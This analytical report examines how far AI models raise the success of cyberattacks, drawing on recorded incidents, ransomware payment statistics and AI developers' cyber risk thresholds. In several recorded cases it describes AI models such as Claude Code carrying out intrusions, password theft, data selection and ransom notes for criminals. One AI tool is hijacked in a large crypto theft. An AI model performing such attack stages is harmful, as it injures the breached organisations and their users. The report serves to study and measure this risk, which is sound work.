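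Control groups without AI are also becoming less realistic. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people experienced in testing networks for weaknesses had used AI for that work in the previous year. A group without AI is still the right comparison for measuring uplift from the baseline, but its members may come to be out of practice at working without AI, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. When deciding whether to release a new model, it may be more useful to compare it with the models attackers already have.

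## Which stages AI carried out in recorded attacks

Real attacks have features that most simulations and trials leave out, such as working defences, victims who react and criminals who pick their own targets. But nobody can rerun them without AI, so they have no control group. The best-documented cases show which stages AI carried out and some of the places where it got stuck, but they are much weaker evidence of how many attacks would have failed, or never happened, without it.

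### Attacks with a person in charge

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish the data without encrypting any of it. Claude searched for exposed remote logins, collected passwords, moved through the networks and helped decide which files to take. It then used the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. AI therefore helped at every stage up to the demand, though the number of organisations that kept the criminal out is unknown.

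That November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, Claude then mapped the targets' internet-facing systems, broke in through a public web server, collected login details and used them to move through a victim's cloud systems. It also compressed tens of thousands of records for removal, but a person directed the final download.

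Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work in this campaign. If people did the rest at their usual speed, each operation took a tenth to a fifth of the usual staff time. That is a saving in time, but most of the 30 targets still kept the attackers out. Claude also sometimes reported login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

The ransomware affiliates who had a person review every step left unusually full records. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) links them to two ransomware groups. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers. The servers held AI chats, stolen login details and 46 versions of a program for encrypting files. The chats contained 8,257 messages from 133 sessions.

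A person wrote instructions for each victim, and commercial AI models carried out the intrusion, according to The Hacker News. The attackers got in through known flaws in remote-access systems and similar software. They then took administrator rights where they could, collected passwords and looked first for finance, personnel, legal and executive files. The estimate of 62 organisations counts targets, not successful extortions.

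The attackers' own logs show mixed results against the security software that large companies use. Reused passwords helped them most. In one case, a single password unlocked the victim's remote access, servers, backups and security controls. The stages of that attack were linked, which multiplying average success rates would miss.

Investigators of an attack on British schools by an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM had evidence only from the victims' side. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 report by the security company Bitdefender, Baciu infers AI's role mostly from timing. Across nine retries, the attacker sent the next version of a failed command after 40 to 101 seconds, whether the change was one detail or a complete rewrite. The attacker took minutes to begin new tasks. Baciu suggests that a person chose the next task and a language model handled the retries. The commands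 also included mistakes typical of a model writing from memory, such as login settings that didn't match the manufacturer's documentation.

The attacker used this method to connect the schools' separate account systems and reach more of them. One wrong setting makes the connection fail, but each error message helps with the next try, so fast retries are a clear advantage at this stage. However, Baciu notes that new connections between account systems are rare and easy for a defender to notice.

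Bitdefender never identified the model or got access to the attacker's machine. Baciu does not rule out that a person copied commands and results back and forth by hand. The case is good evidence of fast, model-like retries but much weaker evidence of how far the attack ran on its own.

### Attacks without approval at each step

In November 2026, Google reported a system its researchers called exploit_agent. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it against organisations that had not yet updated. Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that only two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets.

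*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack that AI ran from start to finish with no human involvement. Google's own description is narrower. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), told Information Age that the automated parts were finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). The first two are preparation, and the third is initial access.

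Investigators found victims' data on the same server, so some attacks clearly went further. They also found scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords, installing back doors and removing rival attackers' back doors, but finding a script doesn't show whether AI or a person ran it. According to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached.

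Google also found that unrestricted automation leaves a noisy trail, which makes these systems easier to detect. Simulations without defenders don't measure this drawback of speed.

Automation also produces many failures. After the makers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Google thought they were probably AI-generated. The number of working exploits therefore rose far less than the total.

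The clearest evidence of scale comes from an attack on PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. Four days after two flaws in the program became public, attackers used AI to test known flaws, draw up target lists and break in. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, reports break-ins on 440 servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise, a monitoring company that tracked the campaign, found that 11 organisations were breached in 26 seconds (*Agents Gone Wild*), too fast for a person to approve each step. In one network, the attackers gained full administrator rights within minutes.

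A ransomware gang would struggle to follow up so many break-ins by hand. Murray and colleagues estimate that attempts that survive the first day take another 6.5 days of work on average. For 395 organisations, that comes to almost 2,600 working days, or about 20 months for the six people who carry out attacks in the modelled gang. By then, many victims would have found the intruders or fixed the flaw. If AI only sped up break-ins, the gang would soon hit a bottleneck at the later stages, unless it sold the extra access or used AI for the later work too.

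Stolen access and passwords are valuable even if the attack goes no further. In September 2026, Google described a criminal who took over an organisation's cloud servers and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a password-theft campaign in less than six hours, according to ITPro. The criminal stole thousands of login details belonging to other organisations (The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026)). The theft may have been a complete and profitable operation for the criminal, and also the first stage of a later attack on the people whose passwords were stolen.

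Government agencies soon reported similar cases. In late November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three targeted critical infrastructure, such as energy or water suppliers, and two of those got in, without major disruption (The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026)). In its first notice, two days earlier, the agency had described every known attack as successful. It did not explain why the count changed. The same week, an Italian agency described agents breaking into large numbers of systems within hours. Its British counterpart reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

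These agencies and Google agree that the attackers mostly use old weaknesses, such as missing updates, default passwords and badly configured systems. AI has made it much easier to find the organisations that have these weaknesses, so attackers can target only those.

### A theft that needed little AI

In the largest recent theft, in late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

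This attack is a poor example of uplift, although it can fairly be called AI-related. The AI tool gave the thieves another way through the victim's defences rather than a skill they lacked. People seem to have done most of the rest through patient work, which a well-funded state group could have done in the baseline.

### Who did what at each stage

The table puts the cases side by side. "Unclear" means that the division of work between people and AI is uncertain at that stage.

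| Case | Preparation and choice of target | Getting in | Moving and searching inside | Final goal | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | AI searched for openings | AI, directed by a person | AI, directed by a person | AI helped choose files, set demands and write notes | At least 17 organisations |
| State espionage, 2025 | People chose targets, AI scanned them | AI | AI | AI packed the data, a person directed its removal | About 30 targets, a few breached |
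| INC and Gentlemen affiliates, 2026 | Person wrote instructions for each victim | AI, with a person reviewing each step | AI, with a person reviewing each step | Data theft as before, encryption unclear | Estimated 62 targets |
| 3AM attack on schools, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Person probably chose tasks, AI probably handled retries | Unclear | Several linked schools |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | AI found flaws and wrote exploits | AI | Unclear | Data stolen, AI's part unclear | Undisclosed |
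| PaperCut campaign, 2026 | AI tested flaws and listed targets | AI | Unclear | Unclear | 395 organisations breached |
| Swiss cases, 2026 | Unclear | AI agents | Unclear | Unclear, no major disruption | Four of five targets breached |
| Binance theft, 2026 | People, over months | Hijacked AI tool belonging to the victim, stage unclear | Unclear | About $6.3 billion stolen | One company |

AI carried out every technical stage up to data theft in at least one real network, so it can do each of those stages when the target is weak enough. The cases where AI ran with the least supervision also have the least evidence about what happened after the break-in. None of these cases shows AI working alone from choosing a target to receiving a ransom payment.

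People mostly kept the decisions about whom to attack, what to approve and when to remove the data. They may have done so because the models made these decisions unreliably, or because the decisions carried the greatest risk and took little time. The records rarely show which reason applied. If the attackers were only being cautious, they could drop the human reviewer as soon as they trusted the models more.

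As long as a person must approve each step, review can limit the number of attacks. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 steps and a person needs a minute to check each one. One reviewer can then supervise about five intrusions in an eight-hour day, and a model that works ten times faster would not raise that number. Letting the model take nine steps out of ten without approval would raise it to 48. Benchmarks of hacking skill would not measure this increase, because it would come from a decision to trust the model with more steps.

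### Breadth of use and linking software

Cases that reach the news are unusual. Guru and colleagues studied a broader group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 recorded actions to ATT&CK techniques. Together, the accounts used AI for all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK current at the time, and the median account used it for 16 techniques.

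Most of that use was preparation. Attackers used Claude to develop malicious software in 560 accounts (67%) and to disguise files or code in 65%. They used it for lateral movement in only 54 accounts (6.5%). Privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact together made up 8.7% of recorded actions.

These shares depend partly on how many attackers reach each stage, so a low share for a later stage doesn't necessarily mean that AI helps less with it. If every attacker used AI at every stage they reached but only one in ten got inside a network, nine tenths of accounts would show no lateral movement. Some attackers may also have known how to do the later work already, bought tools for it or used a different AI model. Like the 12,000 attempts that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, these records show where attackers tried AI, not how much it improved their results.

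Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model could contribute and through which interface, and up to 30 on actual or possible consequences. Guru and colleagues added the three parts together because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score shows investigators which accounts deserve attention, but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

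The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27), explaining about 7% of the variation. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues argue that the group stood out because its software linked the stages, letting Claude run tools, read the results and choose the next step. They expect such software to become the main difference between dangerous users and the rest.

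The evidence against counting techniques is fairly good, since someone can ask for help with 30 techniques and never break into anything. The evidence for linking software is weaker, because it rests mainly on one exceptional group. The score is also partly circular, because it gives extra points for tools that can automate actions and for serious consequences, and this group had both.

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. Accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But Anthropic's scoring gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights, so the scoring itself also produces some of that gap. A better test would take accounts with the same skill and techniques and compare how many organisations they breached with and without linking software.

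The Incalmo experiment by Singer and colleagues comes closer to that test. Its results support Anthropic's conclusion better than the account data do, but only for simulated networks without defenders.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though Anthropic says better detection may explain part of the rise. Requests to build malware and write phishing messages became less common, while requests for help finding accounts inside a network and automating data theft became more common. All of this happened before the autonomous campaigns of late 2026, so the low share of accounts using AI inside networks may already be out of date.

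### Attacks missing from the record

Investigators see different parts of an attack depending on their source of evidence. An AI developer can read the attacker's requests but may not see what happened to the victim, and it can't follow attackers who switch to a model running on their own computer. A security company working for a victim sees the commands but has to guess whether a person or an AI wrote them. A criminal's own server can show both the requests to the AI and the attack on the victim. However, investigators found exploit_agent and the affiliates' chats only because the operators had left their servers exposed, and more careful criminals may use AI differently.

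Recorded AI attacks may be noisier than AI attacks overall, because AI may be easier to recognise in noisy attacks. If attackers carried out 100 noisy AI attacks and 100 quiet ones, and investigators recognised AI in half of the noisy attacks but only 5% of the quiet ones, the record would contain 55 cases, of which 50 (91%) were noisy. The finding that autonomous attacks are noisy could therefore be true of most autonomous attacks or mainly of the ones that people notice.

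Failed attempts are even harder to count. Companies reported the Swiss attacks voluntarily, and an organisation that blocks an automated attack may never notice it, so the 80% success rate implied by the Swiss figures could be far above the true rate. For example, if agents attacked 1,000 organisations and broke into 40, the true success rate would be 4%. If four of those 40 reported the attack and only one of the other 960 did, the reported success rate would be 80%. The Swiss cases are good evidence that agents can breach real organisations, but they are almost useless for estimating how often attacks succeed.

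Criminals' own victim lists have different gaps. The Gentlemen's leak site named 19 British victims between February and November 2026, from state primary schools to a company with revenue of about £325 million. BushidoToken (2026), in *UK Cybercrime Journal*, warns that such sites leave out victims who settle quietly and may include unverified claims. The list also doesn't show which attacks used AI.

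Successful prevention also removes cases from the record. Earlier in 2026, Google found what it believed was the first AI-developed exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented that, according to *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. Researchers know that AI helped with one stage of this attack but will never know what would have happened at the others.

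The missing baseline is a larger problem than any of these gaps, because we don't know what the same criminals would have done to PaperCut's customers using ordinary scripts. They might have broken in just as often but needed longer to prepare, or they might never have tried. Breaching 395 organisations in a short time doesn't by itself show that they needed AI. In 2017 WannaCry, a program that copied itself between computers, infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries without AI.

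Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The timing fits the arrival of much stronger AI models. But defenders were using the same models to look for attacks, so better detection could explain part of the increase, and a single month is limited evidence.

The companies that publish these cases also have a commercial interest in them. Bitdefender and GreyNoise sell protection, Google sells both AI models and security services, and Anthropic can use reports of banned accounts to show that its safeguards work. They have more reason to publish striking cases than ones in which AI made no difference. AI developers might also prefer not to disclose their most damaging failures. These incentives don't make the cases false, but specific observations, such as the timing of commands or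 the number of breached servers, deserve more trust than claims about a new era of cyberattacks.

### The figure of 84% of ransomware attacks

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gave the 84% figure wide publicity. The headline does not define "linked", which could mean that an agent carried out the intrusion, that a criminal used a chatbot to correct an email, or that investigators merely suspected AI. Without knowing which of these the figure includes, readers cannot use it to tell which stages AI carried out.

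This 84% is easy to confuse with a Bitdefender figure that is unrelated to AI. In a study of about 700,000 security incidents, Bitdefender found that 84% of high-severity attacks used tools already present on the victim's machines.

Even with a precise definition, the number would measure how common AI is among attackers, not the uplift it gives them. ITPro quotes Google researchers as assuming that all attackers now use AI in some capacity, which would put the share at 100% whatever the uplift. A share of 84% is also compatible with different uplifts. Suppose 840 of a year's 1,000 ransomware attacks involve AI. If criminals would have carried out all 840 anyway, AI added no attacks. If half of the 840 depended on AI, there would have been 580 attacks without it, and the uplift in the number of attacks is 1.72.

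## Getting paid after a successful intrusion

A ransomware gang that has stolen and encrypted a company's files has finished the technical work but hasn't been paid. The simulated experts in the study by Murray and colleagues treated payment as depending mostly on the victim's ability to pay, the state of its backups, its insurer's advice and its policy on ransoms. They also assumed that affiliates already have tested message templates and professional pricing, so AI would have little to improve.

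The human experts were less sure. Some thought AI could find more damaging files or write more persuasive messages, especially for gangs working in a foreign language. Others replied that company policy often decides the matter, and that the police have professional negotiators who are far better than any AI model. The experts also pointed out that hacking and negotiating skills tended to improve together in older AI models, but newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at technical work and writes little better than earlier ones.

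The experts also saw limits on the size of a ransom. Gangs usually demand what a company of the victim's size can afford, because a larger demand may force it to close. Some experts thought AI might let gangs demand more by finding harsher threats, such as harming a hospital's patients.

### How many victims pay

Chainalysis estimates that the share of ransomware victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing. Four other companies publish comparable figures. Coveware, a company owned by the software firm Veeam, handles extortion cases for victims and gives its rate in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (Veeam, 2026). *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) covers the negotiations of the security company GuidePoint. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market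 That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations hit by ransomware in the past year.

| Company | Victims covered | Period | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Ransomware victims in general | 2025 | 28.8% |
| Coveware | Its own cases | April–June 2026 | 19% |
| GuidePoint | Its own 29 negotiations | July–September 2026 | Just under 21% |
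| Verizon | Ransomware victims in the breaches it examined | 2026 report | 31% |
| Sophos | Surveyed victims whose data attackers encrypted | Year to early 2026 | 48% |

Sophos's figure of 48% is higher partly because it leaves out victims who stopped the encryption. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks in the survey, so if 48% of those victims paid and no others did, 27% of all victims paid. That is close to the Chainalysis figure for 2025. Unlike Chainalysis's data, though, the Sophos survey shows no sharp fall, since 48% is in line with its four-year average of roughly 50%.

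Coveware's payment rate has fallen more slowly than Chainalysis's, from 28% in early 2024 to 19% in the second quarter of 2026, with a peak of 36% in between. GuidePoint's fell from 50% to under 21% in a year, but only nine of 18 clients paid in the first period and six of 29 in the second, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. A gradual decline seems likely, but the evidence that payment rates more than halved in a single year is much weaker.

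Victims who still pay are paying more. Chainalysis's median ransom payment rose 368% in 2025, to nearly $60,000. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the median payment rose from $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026 to $400,000 in the third, while the average fell from $1.88 million to $1.03 million. These swings suggest that a few large cases strongly affect the figures.

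Chainalysis attributes the decline partly to better responses to attacks, stricter regulators and police action, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some ransomware also has encryption flaws that let victims recover their files without paying. AI could help criminals fix these technical flaws.

Better code can't help attackers prove that they have deleted stolen data. A victim who pays to unlock files can test the key immediately, but one who pays to keep files private has to rely on the attackers' promise. When police raided LockBit in 2024, they found data that the group had promised paying victims it would delete. In June 2026, someone reportedly paid a ransom for the deletion of data stolen from the software company Klue. A second criminal group turned out to have samples of the same data, according to Coveware.

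### More attacks, flat revenue

Criminals claimed 50% more ransomware attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but Chainalysis traced only about $820 million in payments, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The widely reported 8% fall in revenue compares this first count with a revised total for 2024, which had grown from $813 million to $892 million as Chainalysis identified more payments. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million. Revenue rose by about 1% whether we compare the first counts for both years or the revised 2024 total with the expected 2025 total.

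Ransom revenue is the number of attacks, times the share of victims who pay, times the average payment. If attacks rose 50% while the payment rate fell from 63.8% to 28.8%, there were 32% fewer payments, and the average payment must have risen by about half to keep revenue level. Had the payment rate and average payment stayed the same, revenue would have risen 50%. The extra attacks apparently brought in almost nothing, as would happen with a strict bottleneck at the payment stage.

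But the number of attacks that gangs claim is a poor measure of how many they carry out. Gangs mainly name victims who haven't paid, so their lists get longer when more victims refuse. If the share of 1,000 victims who pay falls from 60% to 30%, the number of names the gangs have to publish rises from 400 to 700, a 75% increase, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

Large campaigns distort the count too. Cl0p added about 390 victims in one burst in early 2025. Excluding Cl0p's victims, the number of listed victims grew only 5.3% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026). Growth since then looks broader. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 117 groups listed a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, and that 42 of those groups had never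 been seen naming a victim before. At least one group, though, seems to have published a batch of old cases.

Individual gangs have had mixed results. Cl0p has run five campaigns, each using one software flaw to steal data from many organisations at once. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of more than 100 victims paid in the first, in 2021. Coveware thinks the method has since become less effective. Akira attacked record numbers of companies in the summer of 2025, and Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports an above-average payment rate for such high-volume attacks on mid-sized firms. Victims' reluctance to pay is probably holding revenue down, but a gang can still earn more by attacking more companies.

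### The banks behind email spam

The clearest measurement of a payment bottleneck in cybercrime comes from the spam trade. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the sale of medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software from the spam email to the delivered package. They were looking for the stage where spammers had the fewest alternatives and would pay the most to switch.

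Between August and October 2010, researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam, using seven outside sources and copies of spam-sending programs that they ran in a controlled environment. Their software visited the advertised websites and grouped similar pages. They traced the shops to 45 affiliate programmes, which ran the shops, took the payments and arranged the deliveries. The spammers only did the advertising, typically for a commission of 30–50%.

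The researchers then placed orders with the main programmes. Of 120 attempted purchases, banks authorised 76 and completed 56, and all but seven of the completed orders arrived. Each purchase used a different prepaid card, and the card issuer shared its records, so the researchers could see which bank had received the money. In one case, an email advertising Viagra led to a web address registered in Russia, a website hosted in Brazil, a payment page in Turkey and a bank in Azerbaijan, and the package came from India.

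Only 13 banks handled the purchases, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam. Other stages were also concentrated, and one Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses. But spammers could replace an address for less than $1 and rent a new server for as little as $30 a month. Setting up a new bank account took far longer, at least five days with every provider the researchers found, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers.

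They kept placing orders for another four months. Many programmes changed banks during that time, almost always to one already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks. A few test purchases would reveal any new bank, so the issuers could update their blacklist faster than the programmes could open accounts. The researchers did not test this plan and expected political difficulties.

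The spam evidence shows where defenders could have stopped the trade, but not what limited its size. As long as the three banks kept processing payments, better spam could still have brought in more sales. Payment would have become a strict bottleneck only once card issuers blocked it. The comparison with ransomware is also limited, because ransomware gangs take cryptocurrency and don't need a bank to accept them as a merchant. They still need to launder the money, but their biggest constraint is a shortage of victims willing to pay.

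### Attacks that cost more than they earn

Many internet users have weak defences, yet most get through a year unharmed. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains this by the cost of attacks. Someone targeting one person can look for that person's weakest defence, but a criminal who attacks millions has to make a profit overall, even though some of them have good defences or nothing worth stealing. A dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts they opened would be worth.

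Suppose the name of the owner's dog opens one account in 1,000, and each opened account yields $2,000, for an average of $2 per person targeted. If finding each name costs $5, an attack on a million people loses $3 million, even though it opens 1,000 accounts. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents per name, the same attack makes $1.5 million. But if only one account in 10,000 opens, the average return falls to 20 cents per person, and the attack loses money even with AI.

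Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that criminals need either costs that stay low as attacks multiply or an efficient way to find profitable targets. Attacks tailored to each victim have usually had neither. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reports Herley's point that they take far more effort than mass attacks and that attackers often have little idea what a target is worth. AI could help with both problems by researching each target cheaply.

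Ransomware against small firms can make money even if few victims pay. In the scenario by Murray and colleagues, an average attempt takes 4.25 days of work, or about $510 at the assumed Russian wage, and has a 6.4% chance of technical success. If the average ransom is $550,000, a gang covers those wages when 1.4% of the victims it successfully attacks pay. If the average is $100,000, it needs 8% to pay, or 1.9% if AI cut the work to one day. Servers, software and the risk of arrest push the real thresholds higher.

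Cheaper attacks could therefore make it worthwhile to target companies that are less likely to pay. The number of attacks would rise, the average payment rate would fall and revenue would grow slowly, much as the 2025 figures suggest. But this is only one possible explanation, and the payment figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

### AI as an extortionist

AI can help with much of the work of extortion. It can search stolen files for contracts, medical records or evidence of wrongdoing, estimate what the victim can afford, and negotiate in the victim's language. The criminal who used Claude Code for data extortion in 2025 had it do several of these jobs.

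AI's largest advantage here may be handling many victims at once. Each gang in the small-firm scenario has about 13 technical successes a year, which a human negotiator could easily manage. A group that had broken into 395 organisations, as the PaperCut attackers did, would need a large staff to negotiate with them all. AI would let it contact every victim, which could raise the number of payments even if each victim were no more likely to pay.

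Better hacking could also make victims more willing to pay. The simulated experts mentioned that AI might help intruders find backups, and a company that has lost its backups has a much stronger reason to buy the decryption key. A measured payment rate of 30% could therefore rise once AI improves the earlier stages. Finding more backups wouldn't help a gang that only steals data, though.

There is little direct evidence that AI persuades more victims to pay. Payment rates have fallen or stayed level while criminals' use of AI has grown, though they might have fallen further without AI. The rise in median payments could mean that criminals are better at judging how much to demand, or that victims facing small demands have stopped paying. Testing AI's effect would require comparing AI and human negotiators in similar cases, which the existing figures don't allow.

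### Stealing the money directly

Criminals don't need a victim who is willing to pay if they can make the payment themselves. In November 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned of AI-assisted attacks that had caused unauthorised payments at financial firms and payment processors. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes how the attackers changed business records or approval arrangements so that the victims' own payment systems sent the money as if the transactions were legitimate.

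CERT-In did not disclose the total, but a second Indian agency reported individual losses of tens of millions of rupees. In one campaign against Indian organisations, AI agents cut the time between break-in and final impact from days to a few hours. Speed matters more in direct theft than in extortion because the attackers have to finish before someone checks the accounts. The published evidence of AI use is clearer for breaking in and exploring networks than for changing the payment records.

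Theft can bring in far more than ransoms. The Binance theft, of about $6.3 billion, was more than seven times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced in 2025. Criminals can also trick an employee into sending money. Veeam reports that someone used AI to clone a senior executive's voice for a fraudulent transfer.

Direct theft requires a victim whose systems can send large sums, and the attacker has to move the money before a bank freezes or reverses the transfer. According to CERT-In, the Indian attackers exploited weak independent checks on changes to records. A firm can make the attack harder again by requiring a second person to confirm new payment details through a separate channel. This is a fairly cheap defence for banks and payment companies, but it doesn't stop a gang from encrypting their files.

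### Attacks that don't need a payment

Spies and saboteurs don't need their victims to pay. In the small-firm baseline, 1.9% of attempts end in a ransom payment. Using the same methods, a spy who skipped encryption would succeed in 8% of attempts, and a saboteur who skipped collecting and copying the files would succeed in 8.4%. Their usual targets may be much better defended, but if AI doubled their technical success, they would complete twice as many operations, even if companies became more reluctant to pay ransoms.

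Even failed extortion is expensive for the victim. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident, up 11% in a year. If AI doubled the number of successful intrusions while the share of victims who paid fell by half and the average ransom stayed the same, criminals would earn the same amount, but twice as many companies would have to rebuild their systems.

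## How AI developers turn stage results into risk thresholds

Ransom payments and recorded attacks show what criminals did with AI models they already had, but developers have to judge a new model before release, when test results are almost the only evidence. Some developers have published policies that set a threshold, a level of ability or risk at which they must add safeguards. Each threshold depends on a usually unstated assumption about how the stages of an attack combine.

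### The developers' policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

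The second route to a High rating relies on substitution, even though the word "bottlenecks" suggests the weakest-link model. A model that can find and exploit flaws but cannot move through a network still counts as High, which makes sense only if attackers can do the remaining stages themselves or pay someone else to do them.

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* later broadened the description of the High level to include models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The broader description answers much of the objection, although people can still disagree about how much help is meaningful.

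Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches by giving enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Under that wording, small gains at many stages could multiply into enough uplift to reach the threshold. But Google defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, and accepts the risk from any model below them because it should lack those capabilities. This is closer to weakest-link reasoning, since a model that helps a little at nine stages might have none of those capabilities in full.

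According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to define capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The company rewrote this policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since July and provides for published risk reports with external review. An independent analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that offensive hacking is not among the policy's four threat models and has no threshold, even though it drove more of the risk report's changes than any other subject.

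Anthropic has no rule for combining results from separate stages of a cyberattack, but it does test whole attacks. *Section 3*, an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model could attack weakly defended company networks but found no new exploits in an up-to-date, properly configured test system. These findings show which victims are most at risk, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold that requires safeguards in response.

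### The first Critical rating

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, then confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Because OpenAI acted before confirming the rating, Astra needed safeguards unless tests showed it was too weak to be Critical.

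OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases its case mostly on how well Astra finds and exploits flaws. OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag tests because models were solving nearly all of them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but it may have remembered some of them from training. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different one.

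The open-ended tests are stronger evidence. Experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

The security company Irregular also tested Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the hardest level, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That level had only seven challenges, so even a model with a 35% chance on each would fail all seven about 5% of the time. Still, OpenAI's published evidence describes only two well-protected targets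 in detail, and the threshold requires "many". The rating was partly a judgement, and a reasonable one given the consequences of being wrong.

Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run. This result is more relevant to the other Critical condition, which concerns whole attacks. But the range had no security team, and taking it over didn't necessarily require a new kind of attack.

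Irregular tested both models on separate skills and on multistage scenarios, so its results allow a rough check of multiplication.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack tasks | 94% | 100% | 1.06 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | 1.18 |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% | 1.02 |
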